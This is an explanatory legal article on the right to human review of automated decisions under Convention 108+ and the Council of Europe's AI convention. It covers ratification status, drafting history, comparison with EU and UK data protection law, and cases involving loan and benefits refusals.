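# Human review of automated decisions in Convention 108+ and the Council of Europe's AI convention

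## The two treaties and who has joined them

Public bodies and companies use computers to decide things about people, such as whether to pay a benefit, grant a loan or shortlist a job applicant. Human review is the examination of such a decision by a person with the authority to change it. Two treaties of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation based in Strasbourg, bear on when people can expect such a review. Convention 108+ is the organisation's 1981 data protection convention as amended by a 2018 protocol. The AI convention, formally the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, dates from 2024 and is meant to keep AI systems compatible with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. In early December 2026 neither had entered into force, although five countries had declared that they would apply Convention 108+ provisionally among themselves.

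### What joining a treaty involves

Ten Western European states founded the Council of Europe in 1949. It now has 46 members, including all 27 countries of the European Union, but it is a separate organisation. It drafts treaties, and each government decides whether to join them, whereas the EU can pass a regulation that applies directly in every member country, even one whose government voted against it. The Council of Europe's best-known treaty, the European Convention on Human Rights, has its own court, but Convention 108+ and the AI convention do not.

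A government normally joins a treaty in two steps. It first signs as a signatory, which shows that it supports the text and intends to consider joining. It later ratifies, often after a vote in parliament, to consent to the treaty's obligations and become a party. Those obligations start only when the treaty enters into force, which usually requires a minimum number of ratifications. Under general treaty law, signatories must not defeat the treaty's object and purpose in the meantime, but they do not have to carry out its provisions.

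Convention 108+ has stricter requirements for ratification than the AI convention. Under its Article 4, set out in the Council of Europe's *Protocol amending the Convention for the Protection of Individuals* (2018), a state must already have the necessary measures in force in its own law when it ratifies, and the protocol allows no reservations. Parties to the AI convention must "adopt or maintain" measures, but existing legislation can be enough, according to the commentary published with the convention (Council of Europe, 2024). Administrative measures and non-binding guidance can also count. Ratifying the AI convention may therefore change little in a country's law, at least at first.

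### Convention 108 and its 2018 protocol

Convention 108, which protects individuals when others process their personal data, opened for signature on 28 January 1981 and has been in force since 1985. It has 55 parties, nine of them outside the Council of Europe. The 1981 text contains no right concerning automated decisions. The Committee of Ministers (the Council of Europe's decision-making body, where every member government is represented) adopted the protocol on 18 May 2018. The protocol updates the whole convention for both the public and private sectors, and its new Article 9 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that significantly affects them and is made solely by automated means, without having their views considered. Until the protocol takes effect, the older convention remains in force without these changes.

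The protocol opened for signature on 10 October 2018, and Article 37 provides two ways for it to enter into force. The first requires every party to Convention 108 to ratify it. That now looks unlikely, because six Council of Europe members, including Denmark, Türkiye and Ukraine, have not even signed it, and Russia's status as a signatory has been suspended since March 2022. The second became available in October 2023, five years after the protocol opened for signature, and requires 38 parties. The amended convention would then bind only the countries that had ratified, while the other parties would remain bound by the 1981 text.

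Moldova became the 34th state to ratify Convention 108+ on 15 May 2026, according to the Council of Europe's *Republic of Moldova Becomes the 34th State to Ratify the Convention 108+* (2026). Ratification has slowed since 2023. The Dutch government's Treaty Database entry, *Protocol amending the Convention for the Protection of Individuals*, shows eleven ratifications in 2023, none in 2024, two in 2025 and only Moldova's so far in 2026.

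The four missing ratifications could come from countries that have signed but not ratified. Seven are in the EU: Belgium, the Czech Republic, Ireland, Latvia, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Sweden. Norway, the United Kingdom, Cabo Verde and Tunisia are also in this position. The EU countries should not find the protocol's content difficult, since its drafters worked alongside the EU's own data protection reform. The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report to the Protocol amending the Convention* (2018) says they took "utmost care" to keep the two consistent. Low priority is a more likely reason for the EU countries' delay than disagreement, though this is an inference from the overlap, not something their governments have stated.

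Article 37 also lets a party to Convention 108 declare that it will apply the protocol provisionally, before it enters into force. Bulgaria, Cyprus, Estonia, Lithuania and Norway have done so, and the declarations of Bulgaria and Norway took effect on 1 February 2019. Of the five, only Norway has not ratified the protocol. Provisional application operates only between countries that have made the declaration, so Estonia must apply the protocol in its relations with Cyprus but not with Germany, which has ratified it but made no declaration. All five countries also apply the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (Norway through the European Economic Area), which has its own rule on automated decisions, so provisional application probably adds little for most people there.

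### The AI convention

The EU and eleven countries from outside the Council of Europe, among them the United States, Canada, Japan and Mexico, took part in negotiating the AI convention, and 68 representatives of civil society and industry attended as observers. The Committee of Ministers adopted the text on 17 May 2024, and it opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. The convention covers activities across the life of an AI system, from design to retirement, that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Articles 14 and 15 concern remedies, procedural safeguards and notice. Each party must declare how it will deal with private companies that are not acting for the state.

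The AI convention gained ten signatories on the first day and eleven more by June 2026, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*.

| | Signed 5 September 2024 | Signed later |
|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe members | Andorra, Georgia, Iceland, Moldova, Norway, San Marino, United Kingdom | Montenegro (November 2024), Liechtenstein (February 2025), Switzerland (March 2025), Ukraine (May 2025), Bosnia and Herzegovina (December 2025), Armenia (January 2026), North Macedonia (May 2026), Albania (June 2026) |
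| Other states | Israel, United States | Canada and Japan (February 2025), Uruguay (September 2025) |
| International organisations | European Union | |

The table doesn't list EU countries separately because the Union signed as a body. Under its founding treaties, an agreement it concludes also binds its members. Some published totals are much higher than 21 because they count those 27 countries individually. Six of the eleven countries outside the Council of Europe that helped negotiate the text, including Australia and Mexico, have not signed it.

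The AI convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. The EU ratified first, on 15 May 2026, but its ratification counts only towards the total of five because it is not a member state. Bosnia and Herzegovina, a member state, followed on 28 October 2026, according to the Council of Europe's *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2026). The Council of Europe's list for November has no entry for either treaty, so the AI convention still has two ratifications and needs three more, at least two of them from member states.

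Those two will most likely come from the fourteen member states that have signed but not ratified, all of them outside the EU. The intentions of countries such as Norway, Switzerland and the United Kingdom are therefore disproportionately important. Bosnia and Herzegovina is so far the only country to have ratified both the AI convention and the 2018 protocol.

### The United States and the United Kingdom

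The United States has no obligations under Convention 108+. It is not a party to the 1981 convention, and only parties to that convention can sign the protocol. To join, any other country has to accede to both together.

The American position on the AI convention has changed since the United States signed it. The country helped to negotiate the text and signed it on the first day, under President Biden, when the State Department strongly supported it as an affirmation that existing human rights obligations apply to AI. The Trump administration, which took office in January 2025, has argued against international AI rules of this general kind. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, it supported work with "likeminded nations" but complained that too many international efforts had promoted "burdensome regulations" and vague codes of conduct. In June 2026 a State Department official opposed global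 AI standards that adversaries such as Russia and China could shape, but saw some value in coordinating on concrete harms, as reported in Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026).

The United States remains a signatory to the AI convention but has not ratified it, so it has no duty to apply the convention's safeguards. GPPi, a Berlin policy institute, notes in its account of the negotiations that the binding commitments fall on states that ratify. This would still be the case if five other signatories brought the convention into force. At most, parties might invite the United States to share information about what it is doing, as the drafters encouraged them to do with signatories. A person in the United States who wants a human to review an automated decision has to rely on domestic law. Ratification looks unlikely under current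 policy, and even a later government that favoured it could use Article 33, which lets federal countries enter a reservation to accommodate the powers of their constituent states.

The United Kingdom has signed both treaties but ratified neither. It is a party to the original Convention 108 and signed the amending protocol on the day it opened for signature in October 2018, but eight years later it still has not ratified the protocol. It also signed the AI convention on the day it opened.

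Since January 2025 British ministers have spoken well of the AI convention, but the UK has not ratified it. In a written answer in August 2025, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Council of Europe* (2025), the Foreign Office minister Baroness Chapman of Darlington named it as one of the most recent of 151 Council of Europe conventions that the country had signed. She described such conventions as important for practical cooperation with European partners since Brexit. In January 2026 Baroness Lloyd of Effra, speaking for the government, told the House of Lords that the AI convention seeks "to establish a clear international baseline" for AI.

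Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, quoted those words back a few days later. "Fine words, my Lords," he said, and asked when the government would ratify the treaty and how it planned to implement it. Parallel Parliament's *AI Superintelligence Debate* (2026) records the exchange. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* records that he asked again in June 2026, this time citing the government's statement that "existing laws and measures will be enhanced" once ratification happens. That statement implies that British law would offer more under the convention than it does now, which makes the delay harder to dismiss as a formality. The UK had still not ratified the treaty by early December 2026.

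### The standing of the two explanatory reports

The Council of Europe publishes a commentary, called the explanatory report, with each treaty. The two reports create no obligations and do not carry the same weight, but lawyers consult them because the articles are short and general, and the reports contain much of the detail about human involvement in decisions.

The 2018 report says that it "forms part of the context" for interpreting certain terms in the convention. It cites the Committee of Ministers' endorsement of the report and Article 31 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. Article 31 requires interpreters to give a treaty's words their ordinary meaning in context and in the light of the treaty's purpose. A court deciding what it means to take someone's views into consideration would therefore have good reason to read the 2018 report alongside the text of Convention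 108+.

The 2024 report opens with a disclaimer that it "does not constitute an instrument providing an authoritative interpretation" of the AI convention, although it may help readers understand the provisions. A lawyer could still cite it as evidence of what the negotiators intended. Article 32 of the Vienna Convention allows this, but only as a supplementary means of interpretation, to confirm a reading or to settle the meaning where the text is obscure. A government would find it easier to disregard a passage in the 2024 report than one in the 2018 report.

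The AI convention's Conference of the Parties, made up of the parties' representatives, may later help clarify disputed terms. It can recommend interpretations but not impose them, and it meets only when a majority of the parties or the Committee of Ministers asks. Each party should send it a report within two years of joining.

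## The right to be heard on a solely automated decision

Article 9(1)(a) of Convention 108+ gives a person the right not to be subject to a significant, solely automated decision "without having his or her views taken into consideration". The text does not require a human to decide again, so a controller (the person or body that decides why and how to process personal data) may leave a loan application entirely to software if it takes the applicant's views into account.

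The negotiators knew of the stronger wording in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), adopted in April 2016, which includes an express right to human intervention. The *Draft protocol amending the Convention for the Protection of Individuals* (2017), which the Committee of Ministers sent to the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, marked several paragraphs as still under negotiation. The paragraph on automated decisions was not among them, and its wording did not change before adoption. Because the drafters knew the EU's wording and used different words, their silence on human intervention is better evidence that they did not take it for granted than that they did. A lawyer might argue the reverse, since they tried to keep the two texts consistent.

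### The elements of the right

The convention does not define "decision". A loan refusal is clearly one, but a credit score that a bank later uses is harder to classify. Paragraph 75 of the Council of Europe's explanatory report supports a broad reading, because its examples of people who need this right include those who "see their credit capacity evaluated by a software only". Such an evaluation takes place before the lender answers, and a different company may carry it out.

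The decision must also significantly affect the person. Paragraph 75 mentions the limitation of a right and the refusal of a social benefit, but it sets no general threshold. The GDPR covers decisions with legal effects or "similarly" significant ones, so a court can use legal effects as a benchmark. Under the convention, a national court would have more freedom. It could reasonably treat a doubled insurance premium as significant and the choice of an online advertisement as trivial.

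The word "solely" excludes decisions to which a human contributes some judgment about the individual case. A manager who sets a cut-off score for all applicants is making a general policy, so the program's decision on each application is still solely automated. The explanatory report refers to "purely automated" decisions but doesn't specify how much a human must contribute for a decision to fall outside that category.

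The hearing should normally come before the decision takes effect. Paragraph 75 calls for an opportunity to show that personal data may be inaccurate "before it is used", although it also describes a right to "challenge such a decision", which fits a complaint made afterwards. The person does not seem to have to ask for the hearing, since Article 9(1)(a) lacks the words "on request", which appear in the rights to see one's data, to learn the reasoning and to have errors corrected. Article 8 obliges controllers to tell people how to exercise their Article 9 rights.

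### Whether software can consider someone's views

Paragraph 75 says people should be able to put forward their point of view and arguments "in a meaningful manner". They might show that the data are inaccurate, that the profile is irrelevant to their situation, or that some other factor should affect the result.

Software can take some of a person's views into account. Suppose a benefits office's program refuses a claimant because its records show she earns €2,400 a month, when she earns €1,400. She corrects the figure online and uploads a payslip, and the program recalculates and grants the benefit without any official reading what she submitted.

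An irrelevant profile is more difficult. Suppose instead that the program treats frequent changes of address as a sign of fraud, and the claimant has moved four times in a year to get away from a violent partner. The data are all correct, so a program that accepts only corrections to its inputs cannot process her explanation, and running it again would produce the same refusal. Someone or something outside the profile must be able to decide that it should not apply to her.

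In practice, that meant a person in 2018, but a language model can now read her explanation, compare it with the benefit rules and reverse the refusal. Whether this would satisfy Article 9 depends on what "taken into consideration" means. It could mean that her argument was capable of changing the outcome, or that another person thought about it. Paragraph 10 of the explanatory report supports the second reading, since it links data protection to human dignity and to safeguards against treating individuals "as mere objects". Article 9 does not mention human intervention, which supports the first. A country that let software review objections would probably comply if the objections had a real chance of succeeding. A comment box whose contents never affect the decision would fail on either reading.

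Even when a controller involves a person, that person may have little to do. An official could hear the claimant, correct her record and run the program again for a new decision. That would fall short of human review, but Article 9 does not guarantee such review.

### Decisions that a law authorises

Under Article 9(2), the right to be heard does not apply if a law that governs the controller authorises the decision and "also lays down suitable measures" to protect the person's rights, freedoms and legitimate interests. The law need only allow the automated decision, and neither the article nor the explanatory report lists suitable measures. For example, a tax statute might let a computer issue assessments and give taxpayers an appeal to a tribunal. The appeal would probably be enough, and it would bring in a human after the assessment.

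Public authorities stand to gain most from this exception, because their powers usually come from legislation. The refusal of a social benefit is one of the explanatory report's main examples of a decision that calls for a hearing, but a legislature can easily exempt such refusals from the right.

Article 11 allows wider restrictions under stricter conditions. States can use it to limit any of the rights in Article 9 for purposes such as national security, criminal investigation, tax collection and the protection of other people's rights. The restriction must be provided for by law, respect the essence of fundamental rights, and be necessary and proportionate in a democratic society. According to the explanatory report, there must be a "pressing social need" that less intrusive means cannot meet. Article 11 also permits restrictions for archiving, research and statistics where there is no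 recognisable risk to people's rights.

Article 9(2) contains no such necessity test. A legislature could authorise automated decisions simply because they are cheaper, so long as it supplied safeguards. But Article 9(2) removes only the right to be heard. The person can still ask for the reasoning, object, or go to the regulator, whereas a restriction under Article 11 could also let a fraud investigator withhold the reasoning.

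### Reasons, objections and remedies

Article 9(1)(c) entitles people to know, on request, the reasoning behind data processing when a controller applies the results to them. The right also covers partly automated decisions, so a borrower could use it even if a loan officer made the decision with the help of a score. The explanatory report says that credit applicants should learn the logic that led to a "yes" or "no", "and not simply information on the decision itself". Knowing the reasoning also helps people use their right to be heard, since the claimant who fled her partner can't explain her changes of address unless she knows that they counted against her.

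The explanatory report lists commercial secrecy among the interests that Article 11 can protect. A lender could therefore keep its scoring formula confidential, but only if a law provides for the restriction and the restriction is proportionate.

People can also object at any time to the processing of their data, on grounds relating to their own situation. The controller must then stop unless it demonstrates legitimate grounds that override the person's interests or rights. The explanatory report gives legal claims and public safety as examples of such grounds. An objection concerns the use of the data and doesn't entitle the person to a new decision.

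If a controller breaches any of these rights, Article 9(1)(f) provides for a remedy, and Article 12 requires each party to establish judicial and non-judicial remedies. Because the remedy is for the breach, a court could find that the benefits office never considered the claimant's views and send the case back without deciding whether she should receive the money. Under Article 9(1)(g), she can also get help from a supervisory authority, the independent data protection regulator, which can investigate complaints and issue decisions on violations. If she lives in another party to the convention, she can apply through the authority there. Parties may limit the regulator's powers over processing for national security and defence.

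Under Article 3, each party must apply these rules to both companies and public bodies, except for purely personal or household activities. Industry codes of practice can supplement the law but are not sufficient by themselves (explanatory report, paragraph 33). Because the duty falls on states, an applicant would normally rely on the national law that implements the convention, not on the treaty itself.

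### EU and UK law

Article 22 of the GDPR prohibits solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects unless the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. For decisions based on a contract or consent, the controller must provide at least human intervention, a chance to express a point of view and a way to contest the decision. Convention 108+ does not require the controller to have one of these grounds before taking such a decision, and it does not mention human intervention.

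The GDPR and Convention 108+ are closest on decisions that a law authorises. The GDPR's exception for these decisions has almost the same wording as Article 9(2) of the convention, and both leave the "suitable measures" to the legislature. However, the GDPR's preamble includes human intervention among the safeguards, and the EU Court of Justice has relied on that passage to indicate that national laws must provide for human intervention.

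In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to amend Article 22 in its Digital Omnibus package. The proposal replaced the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a rule that controllers may take them "only where" one of the three conditions applies. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights organisations, objected to the shift away from "a prohibition with limited exceptions". Much of the change was in emphasis, but the contract condition would become easier to meet. A lender could rely on it even if a human could have made the same decision.

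The EU's member governments, which negotiate legislation in the Council of the EU (a separate body from the Council of Europe), accepted only part of the Commission's idea. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed an early compromise that appeared to drop the change to the article's structure. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a draft negotiating position from June, then proposed a narrower amendment. It restored the right not to be subject to automated decisions and kept human intervention and the easier contract condition.

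None of this is law yet, so the 2016 wording of Article 22 applies for now. EU ambassadors agreed a later version of the position on 21 October 2026, but Rijo (2026) noted in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* that negotiations could not start until the European Parliament had adopted its own position. On 23 November, Duball still described the package as a set of proposals in *McGrath unpacks European Commission's stance on digital rulebook updates*.

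The United Kingdom's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect in February 2026. A controller can now take solely automated decisions on most of the legal grounds for processing data, without having to show contractual necessity or explicit consent. Stricter conditions remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity. The controller must tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. British law is therefore now closer to the convention's structure, which also permits automated decisions subject to safeguards, but it keeps a right to human intervention, which the convention omits.

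| | Convention 108+ | EU GDPR | UK GDPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| When a controller may take a significant, solely automated decision | If it considers the person's views, or if a law with safeguards authorises the decision | If a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents | On most legal grounds, with safeguards and stricter rules for sensitive data |
| Express right to human intervention | No | Yes, for decisions based on a contract or consent | Yes |
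| Definition of "solely" | None | None in the text | No "meaningful human involvement" |

The convention may require more than EU or UK law on timing. The EU and UK safeguards can operate after the decision, while under paragraph 75 of the explanatory report people would be able to correct their data before it is used. Most EU countries have still ratified the protocol. They must have the necessary measures in place when they ratify, so they presumably regard the GDPR's safeguards as sufficient.

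### A clerk who approves every refusal

Suppose a lender's scoring program recommends which applications to refuse, and a clerk has to approve each refusal. Over a year, the clerk approves all of them. Article 9(1)(a) gives the applicants a right to be heard only if the refusals are solely automated.

The right depends on what the decision is based on, so if the clerk looks only at the score, the decision is still based solely on automated processing. The lender could point out that a person signed off every case and had the power not to. "Solely" is a strict word, and the convention sets no standard for how good the human's contribution must be. But the right would offer little protection if a controller could avoid it by adding a signature.

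The EU Court of Justice dealt with a related problem in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023 (case C-634/21). SCHUFA is a German agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and supplies the scores to banks. A person who had been refused a bank loan asked SCHUFA for information about their score. The agency outlined how its scoring worked but kept the weighting of the factors secret, and argued that the bank had made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused almost all consumer loan applications from people with low scores. Had the Court accepted SCHUFA's argument, Article 22 of the GDPR would not have applied to the agency, because it made no decision, and the bank would have been unable to explain a score it had not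 calculated.

The judgment interprets the GDPR and does not bind anyone applying Convention 108+. Its facts also differ from the clerk's case, in which the clerk and the program belong to the same lender, which has all the information. But the Court's concern about avoidance applies equally to the clerk. Under the Court's reasoning, the program's recommendation could already be the decision, and the clerk's approval would come too late to make it a human one. The convention's explanatory report gives this reading some support with its example of credit capacity evaluated only by software.

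Guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2018 require meaningful oversight by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. If a person routinely applies automated results without any real influence on them, the guidelines still treat the decision as solely automated. The UK's test of "meaningful human involvement" produces much the same result, although ministers can specify by regulation what counts as meaningful.

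The approval rate alone doesn't show whether a decision was solely automated. If the program recommends refusal only for applicants with no income, a careful clerk might agree every time. Better evidence is whether the clerk sees the application or only the score, whether the clerk needs a supervisor's permission to disagree, and how much time the clerk has for each case. A clerk who handles 400 refusals in a seven-and-a-half-hour day has little more than a minute for each. If that clerk sees only the score, a court should treat the refusals as solely automated.

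If a more conscientious clerk spends ten minutes on each file and is free to overturn the recommendation, the decision is no longer solely automated. The applicant then loses the right to be heard under Article 9, even if the clerk never contacts them, but could still ask for the reasoning and object to the use of the data. The AI convention's wider test covers decisions that an AI system substantially informed, so it could include this case.

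## Remedies, human oversight and notice in the AI convention

Article 14 of the AI convention covers decisions that an AI system "substantially informed" as well as those it made, so it can apply to a refusal that a clerk has considered and signed. States must give people enough information to contest such decisions and a way to complain. Article 15 adds procedural safeguards and notice to people that they are dealing with an AI system. Human review appears in neither article, although the first two published drafts of the convention contained a right to it.

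### Information, complaints and remedies

The AI convention (Council of Europe, 2024) requires each party to make "accessible and effective remedies" available for human rights violations that result from AI systems. The duty applies only "to the extent remedies are required by its international obligations", so a country need not offer a remedy that international law does not already require of it. According to the explanatory report, an effective remedy must be able to put the situation right directly.

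Article 14(2) requires records of AI systems that could significantly affect human rights, and of their use. This information must go to bodies authorised to see it and, "where appropriate and applicable", to the people affected. It must be sufficient for those people to contest the decision and, where relevant and appropriate, the use of the system itself. A benefits claimant, for example, might argue that a fraud model was wrong about her, or that the office should not be using it at all. People affected must also have an effective way to complain to a competent authority.

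A government could read "where appropriate and applicable" as permission to send the records to a regulator and nothing to the claimant. That reading is hard to reconcile with the rest of the paragraph, since the claimant can't contest a decision using information she has never received. The explanatory report raises this concern, noting that people may not know that an AI system has affected them, or may lack the information to use their rights. It also accepts exceptions for public order, security and other important public interests.

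The complaint could go to one of the oversight bodies that each party must set up or designate under Article 26. These bodies must be independent and impartial, with the necessary powers, expertise and resources. Article 14 does not require the body receiving a complaint to be able to reverse the decision. A regulator that could only criticise the benefits office would satisfy the complaint clause, but the claimant would need another remedy, such as an appeal, to get her money.

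### Which decisions count

The duty to keep records covers systems with "the potential to significantly affect human rights". The safeguards in Article 15 apply where a system "significantly impacts upon the enjoyment of human rights". An agency should therefore start keeping records when a system could do serious harm, even if no one has been harmed yet. Each party decides whether a particular system meets these thresholds based on its human rights law and the circumstances.

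Each party may also define "substantially informed" for itself, as long as the definition is consistent with human rights law. One country might include any recommendation that an official reads before deciding, while another might include a recommendation only if the official would probably have decided differently without it. A definition that covered only fully automated decisions would be too narrow, because Article 14 separately mentions decisions "made" by the use of the system, and "substantially informed" would then add nothing.

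The AI convention covers some decisions that Article 9 of Convention 108+ does not, because its Article 14 depends on how much the system contributed to the decision. If a clerk conscientiously spends ten minutes on each file, Article 9 doesn't apply, but Article 14 can still apply if the system's score carried substantial weight.

The AI convention is narrower in other respects. Its definition of an AI system is meant to exclude simpler software that only carries out rules written by people. A program that refuses a benefit to everyone earning more than €2,000 a month would probably fall outside that definition, but Article 9 would apply to the program's decisions. Articles 14 and 15(1) also apply only when a system affects human rights. The explanatory report lists welfare benefits, creditworthiness and recruitment among the areas where harm could amount to a violation, but there is no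 human right to a loan, so a rejected borrower would probably have to show discrimination or a breach of privacy.

### Human review as an example

Article 15(1) requires "effective procedural guarantees, safeguards and rights", in accordance with the international and domestic law that already applies, but doesn't list them. Article 8 requires "oversight", without specifying that humans must carry it out.

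Paragraph 103 of the explanatory report covers human review. When an AI system makes or substantially informs a decision affecting human rights, the safeguards "should, for instance, include human oversight", including human review before or after the decision. Where appropriate, the people responsible should have the competence, training and authority to do the job. The system should respond to its operator and have built-in limits that it cannot override.

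The explanatory report describes good human review in more demanding terms than anything in Convention 108+, but the legal obligation is weak. The words "for instance" make human review one possible safeguard among others, and the report is not an authoritative interpretation of the treaty. A country that offered written reasons and an appeal to a tribunal could reasonably claim to have complied.

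Such an appeal would also involve a human, but usually later. A second official could correct a mistaken refusal in a few days, while a tribunal might take months, and some claimants would give up before the hearing.

### How the right to human review disappeared

In 2020, the experts studying whether an AI treaty was feasible thought that people should in principle be able to refuse a decision made or informed by AI if it could significantly affect their lives. They also saw advantages in a framework convention, which sets broad principles and leaves states to work out the details. They thought states would join one more readily and that detailed rules might be premature or obstruct innovation. Vladislava Stoyanova, a legal scholar at Lund University, recounts this history in her article *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

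The Council of Europe's *Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights, Democracy* (2022), dated June of that year, set out specific rights. If an AI system took or substantially informed a decision affecting someone's rights or interests, Article 7 required that the person be told about the system and given "a right to human review". People also had a right to know when they were interacting with an AI system and, where appropriate, the option of dealing with a human. Domestic law would govern how people exercised these rights and could restrict them where necessary and proportionate.

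In January 2023 the Council of Europe's *Revised Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights, Democracy* (2023) kept both the right to human review and the option of dealing with a human, in Article 20. The right to human review no longer covered decisions affecting "legal rights and interests" in general, only those affecting human rights and fundamental freedoms. The duty to tell people about the system's part in a decision now applied only "where appropriate".

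In July 2023, the Council of Europe's *Consolidated Working Draft of the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights* (2023) replaced the right to human review with the general phrase about procedural guarantees that is now in Article 15. An asterisk marked the article as a proposal by the negotiating committee's chair that the committee had not yet discussed. The chair had prepared it after the states' first reading of the January text, so it may reflect objections they raised there. The draft kept the option of dealing with a human. It also kept the right to know, except where the use of AI was obvious.

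By December the negotiators had finished a second reading, and the Council of Europe's *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights, Democracy* (2023) recorded the results. The draft restored human review, but only in an introductory phrase, "Recognising the importance of human review", with "oversight" as a bracketed alternative. It dropped the option of dealing with a human. States would now have to notify people instead of guaranteeing them a right to know, and the words "seek to" appeared in brackets before "ensure". The draft also added a bracketed clause on complaints.

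The Council of Europe's *Draft Framework Convention on artificial intelligence, human rights, democracy* (2024), dated 15 March, omitted the introductory phrase. It no longer bracketed "seek to ensure", and it included the complaints clause in the text. Articles 14 and 15 then had only minor wording changes before the convention was adopted in May.

| Text | Human review | Option of dealing with a human | Notice of an AI system |
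|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Right | Where appropriate | Right to know |
| January 2023 | Right | Where appropriate | Right to know |
| July 2023 | Not mentioned | Where appropriate | Right to know, unless obvious |
| December 2023 | Importance recognised | Not mentioned | Duty to notify, with "seek to" in brackets |
| March 2024 and final text | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Duty to seek to ensure notice, as appropriate for the context |

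Earlier drafts included a right to human review, but states adopted a text without it, which makes it difficult to argue that Article 15 implies one. But paragraph 103 still uses the wording of those drafts when it refers to a system that "substantially informs or takes decisions". This suggests that the negotiators still saw human review as a normal safeguard for such decisions, even though they would not make it compulsory.

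No published document explains the removal. When Stoyanova asked the committee's secretariat, it replied in April 2025 that the preparatory works, including states' positions, were not public. She notes that the Council of Europe usually keeps such documents private. According to a Euractiv report cited in Statewatch's *Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, the United States had also asked for a closed drafting group to prevent countries' positions from becoming public.

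Some early views became public because Statewatch released the Council of Europe's *Compilation of Comments on the Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2022). Japan said that many paragraphs seemed "too ambitious", including those on human review and the option of dealing with a human, and doubted that they were feasible. Switzerland wanted the treaty to build on existing international law and expand it only where necessary. The final text is consistent with both positions. But the comments date from September 2022, ten months before the right disappeared, and don't show who secured the change.

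### Whether existing human rights law fills the gap

Critics can point to the qualifications throughout the two articles. Governments define the main thresholds, must provide information only "where appropriate and applicable", and need only "seek to ensure" notice. The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly (PACE) found that the draft often contained "very general and abstract provisions" because it had to accommodate diverse legal systems. Stoyanova concludes from the drafts that the negotiators lowered the concrete level of protection.

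The AI convention's explanatory report says the treaty is meant to apply each party's existing human rights obligations to AI, not to create new rights. For European countries, these obligations include Article 13 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which entitles anyone with an arguable claim that their rights under that convention have been violated to an effective remedy before a national authority. A benefits office can't avoid Article 13 by attributing a decision to its software, and the European Court of Human Rights can enforce the article. Article 21 of the AI convention prevents governments from using the new treaty to reduce existing rights.

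Article 13 of the European Convention on Human Rights provides a good basis for remedies. Article 14 of the AI convention usefully adds a duty to document AI systems, because a remedy is of little value to someone who doesn't know what to challenge. Article 13 is a less convincing basis for human review. It requires a national authority that can deal with the complaint, but doesn't require an official to look at the original decision again. It also doesn't bind Canada, Japan or the other signatories outside Europe, whose obligations come from other treaties, such as the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights.

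Relying on existing law also assumes that it is clear how that law applies to AI. Stoyanova doubts this, and observed in 2025 that the European Court had not yet ruled on harm caused by an AI system. But she does not think abstract obligations have to be weak. Courts could use the treaty's principles to develop human rights law, and in some contexts its protection of dignity and autonomy might come to include a right not to deal with an AI system. That could eventually restore part of what the negotiators removed, but a claimant could not rely on it now.

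### A benefits refusal that an official signed

The claimant who moved four times in a year to escape a violent partner is again applying for benefits. This time, a machine-learning model flags her as a likely fraud and recommends refusal, and an official reads the recommendation and signs. The example assumes that her country is a party to the AI convention and that the treaty is in force.

The model is an AI system and the benefits office is a public authority, so the convention applies directly. The effect on human rights is probably significant enough, because the European Court treats a benefit that someone is legally entitled to as a form of property, and the right to a fair hearing generally covers disputes about it. Whether the model substantially informed the refusal depends on the national definition, but any sensible definition should cover a case where the official had no other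 reason to suspect fraud.

She should then be able to learn that a model flagged her and that her changes of address counted against her, unless an exception applies, and a fraud department might well claim one. She could complain to a competent authority and use whatever appeal her country already provides. Article 14 doesn't entitle her to be heard before the refusal or to have a second official review it.

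The notice rule in Article 15(2) wouldn't help her, because she dealt with an official and never interacted with the model. The Parliamentary Assembly was concerned about this gap and, according to Digital Watch's *Convention on AI and human rights (CoE process)*, wanted governments to have a clearer duty to tell citizens when AI is used in administrative processes that lead to binding decisions. The June 2022 draft had included such a duty.

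The government might add that she has already had human review, since an official signed the decision and paragraph 103 allows review to take place beforehand. This would be a fair point if the official had the training and authority to disagree, and actually considered her case. The same signature could then both put the decision outside Article 9 of Convention 108+ and count as a safeguard under the AI convention.

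Such a signature may not protect her. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes an experiment in which 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI system. Participants advised by a discriminatory system were as likely to follow it as those advised by a system programmed to be fair, so human oversight did not prevent the discrimination. The fairer system led to less gender bias, although participants' own prejudices still affected their choices. In interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

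The experiment most closely matches the situation of the official who signs with the recommendation in view. It didn't test a reviewer who hears from the person afterwards. The claimant's explanation of why she moved gives that reviewer a specific reason to doubt the model, which the first official lacked. Training may also help. In its comments on the first draft, included in the Council of Europe's compilation, Microsoft asked for public-sector users to be trained and made aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. But training can't replace the claimant's explanation, and paragraph 103 doesn't require the reviewer to ask for it.

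### A government chatbot

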